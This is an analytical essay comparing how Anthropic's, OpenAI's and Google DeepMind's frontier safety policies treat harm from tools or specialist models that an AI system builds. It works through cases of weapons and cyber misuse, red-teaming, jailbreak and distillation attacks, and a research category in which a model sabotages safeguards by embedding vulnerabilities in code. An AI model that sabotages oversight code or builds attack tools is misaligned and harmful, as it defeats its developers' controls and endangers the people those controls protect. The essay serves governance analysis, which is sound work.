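Earlier versions of the policy covered more kinds of weapon. Version 2.1, from March 2025, added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs" in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That wording fits well with counting harm done with tools a model builds, since a tool can raise a weapons programme's capabilities even if nobody in the programme uses Claude. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated safeguards against all four types of weapon. Version 2.2, also from May 2025, treated cyber operations as a capability to keep investigating and set no fixed safeguards for them.

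Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy in February 2026. The changelog describes it as "a comprehensive rewrite", and the reasons are in a separate post. The current table has no cyber row, and its weapons rows name only chemical and biological weapons. The headings of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report also refer to "CB weapons" rather than "CBRN", dropping the letters for radiological and nuclear.

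On either reading, the policy therefore has no separate threshold for cyber attacks. Anthropic still tests for cyber abilities and acts on the results. It limited Claude Mythos Preview to partners doing defensive security work because of the model's cyber abilities, although the policy did not require this. Anthropic states that the policy "is not designed to be comprehensive", and the company deals with legal duties in separate documents.

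The policy may still cover nuclear weapons through its row on automated research. That row gives "weapons development" as an example of a field in which very fast progress could threaten international security, and the ordinary meaning of that phrase includes nuclear weapons.

### How late the automated research threshold comes

The automated research row is the only one about a model's ability to do research and engineering, which building a specialist tool involves. It covers systems that could fully automate or "dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. But Anthropic evaluates only AI research for now, because it thinks AI research suits the strengths of current systems, is easier to assess, and could make every other threat develop faster.

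Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, as long as the automation of research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

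Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so progress is 3 × 3 = 9-fold. A year of doubled progress therefore has to be 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

Version 3.4 made the test harder to meet in one respect. The new speed must be double both the speed Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained speed it has seen without such help. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut progress to 3-fold a year, but AI assistance keeps it at 9-fold, the same as in earlier years. The assistance has doubled the pace, since a 9-fold gain equals two successive 3-fold gains (3 × 3 = 9), but progress is no faster than before the shortage. Anthropic says it would not treat the threshold as crossed in such a case.

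Building a single tool requires far less ability than reaching this threshold. Fine-tuning a protein model might take one engineer a few weeks, and a general model could do it well even if it were far from able to replace a company's research staff. A model could also build excellent biology software without speeding up AI research at all, in which case this threshold would never apply.

Anthropic used to have a lower threshold, closer to tool building. Version 2.1 separated the ability to "fully automate entry-level AI research work" from the ability to accelerate progress dramatically, and the current table has no entry-level threshold. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold but said that ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult. According to Zinner, the company declared the current threshold met on 10 November,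 in a filing for its stock-market listing. If fine-tuning a specialist model resembles entry-level research, which seems reasonable, models could meet the current threshold nine months or more after they become able to build such tools. The nine-month figure is only a rough guide, because the two dates mark different kinds of judgement.

Writing and running training code is a large part of both AI research and building specialist models, so a model that is good at one will usually be good at the other. When Anthropic added its first threshold for AI research in 2024, it suggested that the threshold might serve as an early warning for automated research in other fields. But a threshold set at double the speed of progress would not give a very early warning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* makes a related criticism of the February 2026 Risk Report, finding that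 Anthropic's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. Anthropic acknowledges that it "may be sensible" to add earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

Anthropic based its November declaration on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, says that this model has not met the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had already considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although it agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

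Once a developer reaches this threshold, the recommended safety argument expands to cover any catastrophic harm by any user, including teams backed by powerful states. This would include harm from cyber attacks and nuclear weapons. For outside users, though, Anthropic again limits the harm to what occurs "via their usage" or through stolen weights. The clause on malicious employees has no such limit. It requires that they "will not be significantly enabled to cause catastrophic harm", and that developers take account of "internal tools that are less restricted than product surfaces". Anthropic probably means versions of its models with fewer filters, but the literal wording would also cover a program that Claude wrote for the staff.

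Anthropic's plans at this level mostly concern its own laboratory. It wants complete logs of its AI development, which would record Claude training a specialist model inside the company but not a customer using Claude to do the same elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that on 30 November chief executive Dario Amodei announced a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. The wait wouldn't delay a customer who asks the new model for a specialist tool.

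### Who decides, and what the Risk Reports examine

The Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets the policy, would be the first to decide whether a tool counts. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers procedures, "not substantive outcomes", so it would be unlikely to challenge a narrow reading of CB-1. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* values the new Risk Reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

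Outside experts can raise the question if they are asked to review a Risk Report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from Anthropic's board, can order an external review of any Risk Report, though the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report. A full external review is required when a report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the automated research threshold. Anthropic declared that threshold met based on models it has yet to build, so it is unclear whether any existing model counts as highly capable, and the officer again makes the initial interpretation.

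After reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that it intended to "proactively clarify policy ambiguities". It revised the automated research threshold twice in 2026, once after readers pointed out an ambiguity. The policy's changelog has no entry clarifying whether a tool that Claude builds counts as help from Claude.

Risk Reports would be a good place to address harm done with tools a model builds. They must cover at least the threats in the table, and Anthropic can add more. The August report covers four threats, which match the table's four rows. Two of them became more severe after February, according to a blog post on computer security, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), but neither rose above "low". The reports tend to organise risk around use of the models. In its chapter on misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats harm from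 the company's internal use separately from harm from external use. The February report's chapter on non-novel weapons weighs the evidence on universal jailbreaks and then gives about a page to "Other threat variants", where harm done through such tools would naturally fit.

A lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August shows why harm done with tools a model builds deserves its own analysis. Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons had not run on 133 million conversations with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Switching the classifiers on protects against later dangerous conversations, but if a contractor had already used one to write a dangerous program, that program would still work.

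## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

In version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, each threshold describes something that an AI system might be able to "help someone do" or do "on its own" and that could meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. When a program the model built runs on a stranger's computer, the model is not acting on its own, so harm done with the program normally has to count as help. Thresholds worded as help therefore leave much more room to include such harm than thresholds worded as independent action.

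OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes High capability as one that "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and Critical capability as one that could create new pathways. When thousands of people copy a tool, the result is usually more attacks of a familiar kind, which is closer to High than to Critical.

Some thresholds can be met in either of two ways. The table lists each way in its own row, under a short name, with answers to the first four of the five questions. The answer to the fifth, about tests and safeguards, is much the same for every row because OpenAI wrote one set of rules for all of them.

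| Threshold | Subject | Verb | Whose abilities | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | The model | "provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Novices | Tools of 2021 |
| Biology and chemistry, Critical: expert clause | The model | "enable" | An expert | None given |
| Biology and chemistry, Critical: full-cycle clause | The model with tools and equipment | "complete" | The model's own | None given |
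| Cyber, High | The model | "removes existing bottlenecks" | Nobody named | Undated |
| Cyber, Critical: zero-day clause | A "tool-augmented model" | "identify and develop" | The model's own | None given |
| Cyber, Critical: whole-attack clause | The model | "devise and execute" | The model's own | None given |

### Biology and chemistry

A model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical capability if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. To judge whether assistance is counterfactual, OpenAI compares it with a baseline in which novices have unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

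A program that a model wrote after 2021 is therefore outside the baseline, even if thousands of people have since downloaded it. OpenAI's wording is clearer than Anthropic's footnote on novel weapons because "tools" covers ordinary software as well as trained models. Anthropic's footnote fixes the date only for AI models.

The words "unlimited access" can also reduce what counts as the model's contribution. If a model only rewrites a program from 2020, the novices in the comparison already have the original. Suppose, as an invented example, that 2 in 1,000 novices would succeed with the original, which takes months to learn, and 5 in 1,000 would succeed with the model's simpler version. The model's contribution is then the extra 3 in 1,000.

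The model must provide its assistance "to" novices, so it is unclear whether the threshold covers a program that an expert builds with ChatGPT and gives to them. Assistance can be indirect, as when a publisher assists students with a textbook that their school hands out. But if the expert spent months designing and correcting the program, much of the help came from the expert. OpenAI describes the risk behind the threshold as more likely and more frequent terror attacks by "non-state actors", without specifying where the attackers got their help. It seems better to read the threshold as covering such programs, as long as OpenAI subtracts the expert's contribution.

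At the Critical threshold, the expert clause covers a model that can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector". OpenAI's example is something comparable to a new agent in the US Centers for Disease Control's Class A, with high mortality and easy transmission. An obvious way to enable an expert is to build them a design program, and experts are most likely to know what program to ask for. The clause doesn't require the general model to be running when the expert uses the program.

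OpenAI also describes the danger as "proliferating the ability" to create such a threat. People who share a finished program do spread that ability, but the phrase could equally refer to wide access to the model itself, so it only mildly supports the broad reading.

The full-cycle clause covers a model that, once connected to tools and equipment, can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat "without human intervention". The model might use laboratory robots or a university's structure-prediction program. Harm from the combination counts even on the narrow reading, because the general model is still carrying out the cycle. This is true even if the model wrote one of those programs itself along the way. But if someone takes that program to another laboratory and runs it without the model, the clause no longer applies, because the model isn't completing the cycle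 and a person has intervened.

OpenAI mentions tools in the full-cycle clause but not in the expert clause. This seems to be weak evidence that it meant to exclude them from the expert clause. A language model can't do laboratory work without equipment, so OpenAI had to mention equipment in a clause about completing that work. It didn't need to list methods in a clause about enabling an expert.

OpenAI prioritizes biological tests, because biological threats could be more severe than chemical ones, and uses the results as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. A model that was much better at building chemistry software than biology software might therefore be rated below High, even though the High threshold also covers chemical threats.

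### Cybersecurity

OpenAI defines its cybersecurity category as a model's ability to assist in "the development of tools and executing operations" for defence and offence. Anthropic's policy contains nothing so explicit about tools. But OpenAI's definition only describes what the company tracks, and the thresholds do not repeat the phrase about developing tools. Writing an attack tool does not qualify a model as High unless the tool also does what the threshold describes.

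A model meets the High cyber threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, "including by" automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws. Because "including by" introduces examples, a model can also meet the threshold by removing a bottleneck in a way OpenAI didn't list. One bottleneck is a shortage of people who can write exploits, and a program that writes exploits removes it whether or not the general model is still running.

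Model-built tools resemble the listed methods closely enough to qualify even if the general phrase covers only methods like its examples. Lawyers often read such phrases that way, and a defender of the narrow reading might do the same here. If a bookkeeper writes a program that sends out a firm's invoices, her colleagues will say she automated the invoicing, even though she is on holiday when the program runs. A model that writes a flaw-finding program has automated the discovery of flaws in the same sense.

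The High threshold also doesn't specify an attacker, so the person who builds the tool need not be the one who uses it. The number of copies matters because the threshold is about scale. OpenAI describes the associated risk partly as "scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks", which is a likely result when many people copy one tool. Of OpenAI's biology and cyber thresholds, this one fits the broad reading best.

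However, the word "existing" causes the same problem as "currently" in Anthropic's CB-2. If a published program has already ended the shortage of exploit writers, a literal reader could conclude that a new model that writes a similar program removes no existing bottleneck. A baseline date would avoid this problem. The cyber threshold doesn't give one, but OpenAI suggests 2021 in its criteria for deciding which risks to track.

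A model meets the zero-day clause of the Critical threshold if, given tools, it can find flaws unknown to the software's makers and develop working exploits for them, at all severity levels, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention. The model doesn't have to attack anyone. People can copy and keep an exploit, so the clause covers the ability to build one even if the harm comes when someone else runs it months later.

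A program that finds new flaws is a harder case. If the model builds and runs the program, the program is one of the model's tools, and the flaws it finds count as the model's discoveries, but flaws found by a stranger running it alone do not. The clause concerns what a model can do, which limits the effect of this distinction. A model that can build such a program unaided can usually run it too, and would then meet the clause whether or not the stranger's findings counted. The distinction can change the result when a person has to help build the program, or when building it takes more time or computing power than OpenAI allows in a test.

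The whole-attack clause requires a model to "devise and execute" novel attack strategies from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. If a model writes a self-contained attack program and a person later launches it against a target he has picked, the model has devised the strategy but the person has executed it. This clause therefore supports the narrow reading. However, a model that launches the program itself might still count as executing the attack, even if the program keeps running after the model has stopped.

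Two later OpenAI documents, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra*, paraphrase the zero-day clause and leave out "tool-augmented". Taken literally, the shorter wording would cover only what a model can do without tools, which is a harder test to meet. The omission is probably shorthand, since OpenAI explained Astra's Critical rating by what the model can do "with the right tools and access". The same explanation replaces "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step". Under that looser wording, a model that needed occasional advice to build a flaw-finding program might still qualify.

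### Which risks OpenAI tracks

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. It applies these criteria to whole areas of capability, and biology and cybersecurity have already met them. The criteria therefore can't exclude a particular route to harm from a threshold. They are still evidence of what OpenAI thinks is worth counting, and they could influence the threat models, which its Safety Advisory Group has to approve.

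A risk counts as plausible if OpenAI can identify "a causal pathway for a severe harm" that frontier AI enables. A pathway that runs through a tool built by a model meets that description. Measurability is harder to establish because OpenAI needs tests of capabilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm", and no laboratory test can predict how many people will copy a program or what they will want to do with it.

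The criterion requires only a measure of capability, though, and OpenAI can test how well a model builds tools. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of one exploratory test, EUREKA-Bench, in which a model develops and implements new prediction methods for computational biology. OpenAI scores each method's accuracy and novelty separately. A high score would be evidence that the model can make useful specialist software, even if nobody knows how far the software would spread.

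An outcome is net new if nobody could currently achieve it with existing tools and resources, without frontier AI. OpenAI adds that the scale, the attacker and the cost all matter. If an attack cost $1 million in 2021 and a program built by a model cuts that to $10,000, the attack is net new only at the lower cost.

If the baseline were the tools available in 2026, the cheap attack would no longer count as new once the program was public. OpenAI gives 2021 as the date for existing tools, but introduces it with "e.g.", and "currently" in the same sentence suggests the present.

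A separate rule lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. A person who posts a model-built program online is not a frontier developer, so the rule does not let OpenAI loosen its safeguards in response.

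### Which models OpenAI tests

The framework applies to "covered deployments", such as every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, any agent that substantially advances the frontier, and major changes like releasing a model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it. The framework also covers updates and distilled models with unexpectedly large gains in capability. A program that a customer builds with ChatGPT isn't an OpenAI deployment, so the framework doesn't require OpenAI to test it. Harm from that program could still count toward the rating of the model that built it, because the list of covered deployments doesn't limit which ways of causing harm count.

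If OpenAI used GPT to train a specialist protein model and then released it, the framework could apply to the specialist directly. The general rule covers any new deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report addresses the risks. A specialist that let an expert develop a dangerous new agent could meet the expert clause by itself. It is less clear whether the framework covers an ordinary program that contains nothing learned from data, because such a program isn't a model. The Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision when a model's coverage is unclear.

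A footnote relaxes the rules for models that OpenAI itself distils, fine-tunes or quantises (compresses to run on cheaper hardware). If the original was below High, the new version ordinarily needs no extra safety measures, "barring reason to believe a significant increase in capability has occurred". This is sensible for a compressed copy, which will rarely be better than the original, but riskier for a model fine-tuned for one task, which may be much better at it. The exception would apply only if OpenAI suspected the improvement.

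The footnote matters less for OpenAI's newest models because the relaxation applies only to versions of models below High. Both of the November 2026 models are High in biology and chemistry and Critical in cybersecurity, according to the system card passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The relaxation also covers only models that OpenAI makes, so it doesn't address a specialist model that a customer trains with GPT's help.

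Under OpenAI's elicitation rules, evaluators should approximate the full capability that "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could extract. They use the highest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available. The rules allow them to give a model a week to build a program and then measure what the program can do. But they have no particular reason to do this if the threat model doesn't include anyone who receives a finished tool.

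The framework's worked example of a biological evaluation covers useful information and the direct use of tools, such as ordering materials over the internet, but doesn't mention building tools. But OpenAI regards any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do, and promises to reassess its tests as techniques improve. If a customer published a surprisingly powerful program built with GPT, that would be a good reason to reassess them.

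### The innocent builder

Suppose a hospital's security engineer asks GPT for a program that finds flaws in patient monitor software. She fixes her own hospital's monitors and publishes the program so others can do the same. A stranger then uses it to attack a hospital that hasn't fixed its monitors.

OpenAI plans separate safeguards for "two of the main ways" in which severe harm can happen, which are a malicious user using the model to cause harm and a misaligned model causing it on its own. The example fits neither, because the engineer who used the model had no malice and the malicious stranger never used it. The model wasn't misaligned either, since it did what the engineer asked.

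The phrase "two of the main ways" allows for others. OpenAI first identifies the plausible ways harm could occur in a particular deployment, then must match each one to safeguards and estimate the remaining risk in a Safeguards Report. OpenAI could therefore include the engineer's case without changing the framework.

The example safeguards fit the engineer's case less well. OpenAI's appendix on malicious users lists three arguments a developer could make, including robustness, which relies on the model refusing harmful tasks, and monitoring, which catches misuse before it reaches an unacceptable scale. Neither of these helps much when the engineer's request is legitimate and the misuse happens on someone else's computer.

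The remaining argument, trust-based access, is more promising. It requires that people with access to the model "will not use it in a way that presents an associated ...". This applies whatever the user's intentions, so publishing a dangerous program could count as a risky use even if OpenAI has vetted the engineer who publishes it. OpenAI also lists tailored usage policies among its possible safeguards, and these could restrict what trusted users publish.

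*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, says that the sections on safeguards generally don't state what level of assurance OpenAI needs, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". If OpenAI did consider the engineer's case, the framework would leave it to the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leaders to decide how much remaining risk was acceptable.

*Path to Astra* is harder to read as including her case. In it, OpenAI writes that it needs to cover "two pathways" to severe cyber harm, malicious actors using the model and unauthorised actions by the model, and doesn't say there are others. Yet OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first and then to expand defensive use through its Daybreak Blue programme. This could make cases like hers more common, because defenders have good reasons to write flaw-finding programs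 and share them.

OpenAI comes closer to recognising the problem in its work on distillation. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, describes an attacker who trains a second model on a frontier model's outputs and uses it for cyberattacks that the frontier model would have refused to help with. OpenAI treats this as a safety risk even though the frontier model takes no part in the attack. The paper adds that a second model could learn offensive skills from many benign outputs, such as help with coding and defensive security.

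OpenAI has strengthened its protections against this, especially for the private reasoning that a model generates before it answers. In an internal test, the average success rate of attempts to extract that reasoning fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, each with its own safeguards. This is good evidence that OpenAI takes harm from derived models seriously. It is weaker evidence about the thresholds, because the measures are safeguards and they target people acting without authorisation, whereas the engineer had permission.

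In one place, OpenAI counts harm done through finished code. Its research category on undermining safeguards includes a model that sabotages them over time by "embedding vulnerabilities in safeguards code". Such a flaw could do damage long after the model wrote it. Like Anthropic's row on misaligned AI, this is evidence that a delay doesn't by itself put harm outside the framework, although OpenAI was thinking of a model that acts against its developer.

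### Nuclear weapons and AI self-improvement

Nuclear and radiological risks have no High or Critical threshold. In version 2, OpenAI moved them to its research categories, which it studies but does not yet track in the same way as biological, chemical and cyber risks. The definition covers a model that could enable someone to create a radiological threat, or "enable or significantly accelerate" work on a nuclear one without detection. A simulation program written by a model could plausibly accelerate such work, so the wording is consistent with counting harm done with tools a model builds.

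However, OpenAI commits to much less if a model has this ability. It says it will heighten safeguards and consider further action in consultation with the US government, but it defines no level at which it must delay a release. It explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that building a weapon also requires fissile material and specialised equipment. Those physical requirements also limit what a program can contribute. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework, which deals with legal obligations, lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together.

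The self-improvement category covers only AI research, so a specialist biology model that an AI model builds for a customer doesn't count. A model reaches the High threshold if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with those researchers' 2024 baseline. Because the threshold is based on impact, a program that the model builds for those researchers counts if it speeds up their work.

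OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement could still be a useful warning. A mid-career research engineer can usually fine-tune a specialist model, so a general model at this level probably can too. Models seem likely to reach Anthropic's current threshold for automated research later. In the passage thezvi quotes, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released at High for self-improvement.

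But reaching High in this category does little to stop customers from building dangerous tools. The only specific requirement in OpenAI's table is better security, which mainly protects the model from theft and tampering. In biology and cybersecurity, High also requires safeguards against misuse.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is fully automated AI research. A model reaches it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (four weeks, for example) and keeping up that pace for several months. A model could build excellent specialist tools well before it reaches this threshold.

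### The rewrite and new proposals

When OpenAI published version 2, it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. It designated Astra as Critical in September 2026 under the existing text. Version 2 gives illustrative safeguards only for High models. For a Critical model, its guideline is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI described the measures it took for Astra in blog posts, so readers now need both the posts and the framework to see how the Critical level works in practice.

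In August, OpenAI wrote that it "will evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment, but it gave no date or new thresholds. Axios reported that most of the document dates from 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, still uses the three tracked categories and the High and Critical levels. The next day, OpenAI described new rules for its laboratory, including training frontier models without live internet access. This restriction helps contain a model during training but does not affect a program that a customer builds after release.

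The plans published so far give little reason to expect the rewrite to settle whether harm done with model-built tools counts. The August announcement focuses on monitoring, alignment and security, which protect against what a model does while it is running. OpenAI could resolve much of the doubt about cybersecurity by repeating the phrase "development of tools" in the thresholds, and similar wording would help in biology.

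On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a different kind of threshold for the whole industry. It recommends using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. A perplexity threshold would apply to a general model whether the danger came from its answers or from the tools it builds, because the measure doesn't depend on how harm happens. The threshold would be of little use for the tools themselves. A protein model that GPT had built might never have learned to predict ordinary text, so its perplexity on such text wouldn't measure what it could design.

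## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework states its thresholds for weapons and cyber attacks as amounts of added harm. This wording is easier to read as covering harm done with tools a model builds than Anthropic's or OpenAI's wording is, although other passages in the framework partly weaken that reading.

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) appears to be 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. Google DeepMind's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* listed it as the newest version in July. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, still uses the Critical Capability Levels, for severe harm, and the Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but lesser harm. The table gives the answers to the first four of the five questions. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and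 nuclear.

| Threshold | Subject | Verb | Whose abilities | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons, critical | The model | "Provides" uplift that results in added expected harm | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI |
| CBRN weapons, tracked | The model | "Provides" uplift that results in a material risk of attacks | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI |
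| Cyber, critical | The model | "Provides" uplift that results in added expected harm | Nobody named | A world without generative AI |
| AI research, acceleration | The model | "Has been used to accelerate" | Nobody named | Past rates of AI progress |
| AI research, automation | The model | "Can fully automate" | The model's own | Google's own teams, at about the same cost |

### Help at any stage

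Google DeepMind describes the CBRN and cyber areas as risks of models "assisting in the development, preparation, and/or execution" of a threat or attack. Because of "and/or", help with one stage is enough. If Gemini writes a program in January and someone uses the program to design a weapon in June, Gemini has assisted in the development, even if no one still uses Gemini by then.

The thresholds also include an outcome. A model reaches the critical CBRN level if it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" and this results in additional expected harm at a severe scale. Because the level depends on added expected harm, it doesn't exclude deaths that result from a program Gemini wrote. The framework gives no number for a severe scale.

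The threshold for harmful manipulation covers only changes in people's beliefs and behaviour "over the course of interactions with the model". If Gemini writes a leaflet that somebody hands out a month later, the leaflet's effect on readers doesn't count. The CBRN and cyber levels contain no such limit, which supports reading them to include harm done with tools a model builds.

The framework also treats a model that reaches no threshold as acceptable to deploy, because such a model should lack the abilities needed to "substantially contribute" to significant or severe harm. A model that builds excellent software for designing weapons would contribute substantially to such harm. This reasoning holds only if the thresholds count harm done with that software.

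Earlier versions seem to have been less open to the broad reading. The first, from May 2024, had a separate area for autonomy, an ability of the model itself, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that with version 3 the company began assessing added real-world harm more directly, "rather than primarily focusing on model capability in isolation". A program the model wrote can add to real-world harm when someone else runs it, without changing what the model can do in isolation.

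### Which attackers and which scenarios

Google DeepMind limits its CBRN levels by the attacker's resources, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI limit their thresholds for known weapons by the attacker's training. A biochemist with a doctorate and very little money therefore seems to count under Google DeepMind's wording, and she would know what program to ask an AI model to build. The framework doesn't define low or medium resources. Its only comment on such actors is that they are unlikely to be as good at stealing model weights as the groups in OC3, the middle category in a ranking of attackers by the research organisation RAND.

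The people who pay for a tool may also have far more money than the people who use it. In an invented example, training a specialist model costs $2 million and running a finished copy costs $50. A group with $100,000 could not afford the training, but it can easily run a copy that a richer group passes on. The level concerns uplift to actors with few resources, so the poorer group's gain should count. A defender of the narrow reading could reply that the richer group, not Gemini, provided the uplift.

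If a government weapons programme uses the same specialist model, the harm doesn't count. Google DeepMind is the only one of the three developers whose current weapons thresholds name nuclear and radiological weapons. But building a nuclear weapon usually takes a state's resources, so the limit on which actors count may exclude most nuclear harm.

The framework doesn't define "reference scenarios" either. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro explains how the company chooses its CBRN scenarios but doesn't list them. Staff look for situations where the model could plausibly give threat actors enough uplift to cause added harm at a severe scale. They draw on public literature, case studies, expert surveys and their own judgement, then prioritise scenarios by their estimated harm. The company calls these estimates highly uncertain and plans to keep looking for more scenarios.

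The same report describes red-teaming, in which experts play the attacker and work through each scenario in stages. For each stage, they have a short summary of what a person could find on the internet, and they try to extract information from the model that would help a particular kind of attacker get further.

The company also seems to have information in mind elsewhere. The Gemini 3 Pro report describes the whole CBRN area as "information risks", and *Gemini 4 Argon*, by thezvi, quotes Google explaining the critical CBRN level as a potential for "informational uplift". This wording suggests scenarios in which an attacker asks questions and receives answers, whereas a design program gives its owner something closer to a skill. But source code is also information, so the evidence for a narrow reading is only moderate.

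If the attacker asks Gemini questions in every reference scenario, harm done with a program Gemini built can't count toward a threshold, however great the harm. Google DeepMind could add a scenario about such a program without changing the framework's text, but outsiders might never know whether it had.

These limits can cancel the effect of the broad reading. In the earlier example, a model's direct help caused 50 expected deaths a year, a tool it built caused 80 more, and the threshold was 100. Suppose well-funded groups account for 30 of the 80, and another 20 happen in ways that no reference scenario covers. Then only 30 of the tool's deaths count, and the model stays below the threshold with a counted total of 80, although the full total is 130.

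### Innocent builders

In a footnote near the start of the framework, Google DeepMind describes misuse as "threat actors using critical capabilities of deployed or exfiltrated [stolen] models to cause harm". This description applies to both the CBRN and the cyber levels, because the company classes both as misuse.

A terrorist who has Gemini write a design program and runs it months later fits this description, since he has still used the model's capabilities to cause harm. A group also fits if one member builds the program with Gemini for the others to use in an attack.

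Suppose the hospital engineer from the previous section had used Gemini to build the program she published, which finds flaws in patient monitors. Her case would not fit the framework's wording, because she isn't a threat actor. The threat actor is the stranger who attacked a hospital, and he used only her program, not the model.

The ordinary meaning of the footnote's definition of misuse leaves out the engineer's case, so the framework seems to support a position between the two readings, in which harm done with a tool counts if somebody built the tool to cause harm. One could argue that the stranger used Gemini's capabilities indirectly. It is also plausible that Google DeepMind wrote the footnote only to distinguish misuse from misalignment, which the same sentence mentions, and never meant it to settle cases like the engineer's, but the framework has no other definition of misuse.

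### Narrow tools and foreseeable paths

Version 3.1 added a glossary, which defines models as systems that "display significant generality" and can perform a wide range of tasks. A program that only designs proteins isn't a model in this sense, so Google DeepMind doesn't have to assess the program itself. The glossary also treats different versions of a system as one model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A copy of Gemini fine-tuned to design proteins might therefore still count as Gemini, while a protein model that Gemini trained from scratch would not.

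Like OpenAI's list of covered deployments, the definition limits what the company must test but doesn't limit which harms count toward the general model's own rating.

Google DeepMind sets its critical levels by identifying "the main foreseeable paths" to severe harm and then the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. A path through a tool that a model builds now seems foreseeable. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) lists "the creation of increasingly capable biological tools themselves" among the ways AI could make the worst attacks worse. It also warns that non-experts may use AI agents to assemble or adapt tools for narrow tasks.

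The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing whether models can modify, reconstruct or adapt biological tools, including tools whose makers restricted access to them or filtered the data for safety. It notes that developers have made tests for AI agents a near-term biosecurity priority and cites a July 2026 document by Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs.

The Forum's brief came out three months after version 3.1. Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year, and considers "information shared through industry forums" when it does. The next review is due by April 2027 and would be a natural occasion to add a path to harm through tools that a model builds. Deciding whether that path is a main one takes judgement, and the framework doesn't name who decides. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the new section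 on governance thin and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

Including harm done with tools a model builds could also lower the level of ability at which the model is considered dangerous. Suppose that designing a harmful agent directly takes expert judgement about proteins, while training a specialist model to design it takes only good programming and the right data. If models become good at programming before they become good at protein design, they can cause the harm earlier by building a tool, and a developer that had studied only the direct path would notice the danger too late.

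### "Systems that will likely be produced with the model"

When Google DeepMind evaluates a model, it adds scaffolding, computing power and other augmentations so that it can also assess "systems that will likely be produced with the model." The phrase "produced with" is ambiguous. These systems could consist of Gemini and the scaffold around it, or they could include programs and specialist models that Gemini built and that run without it.

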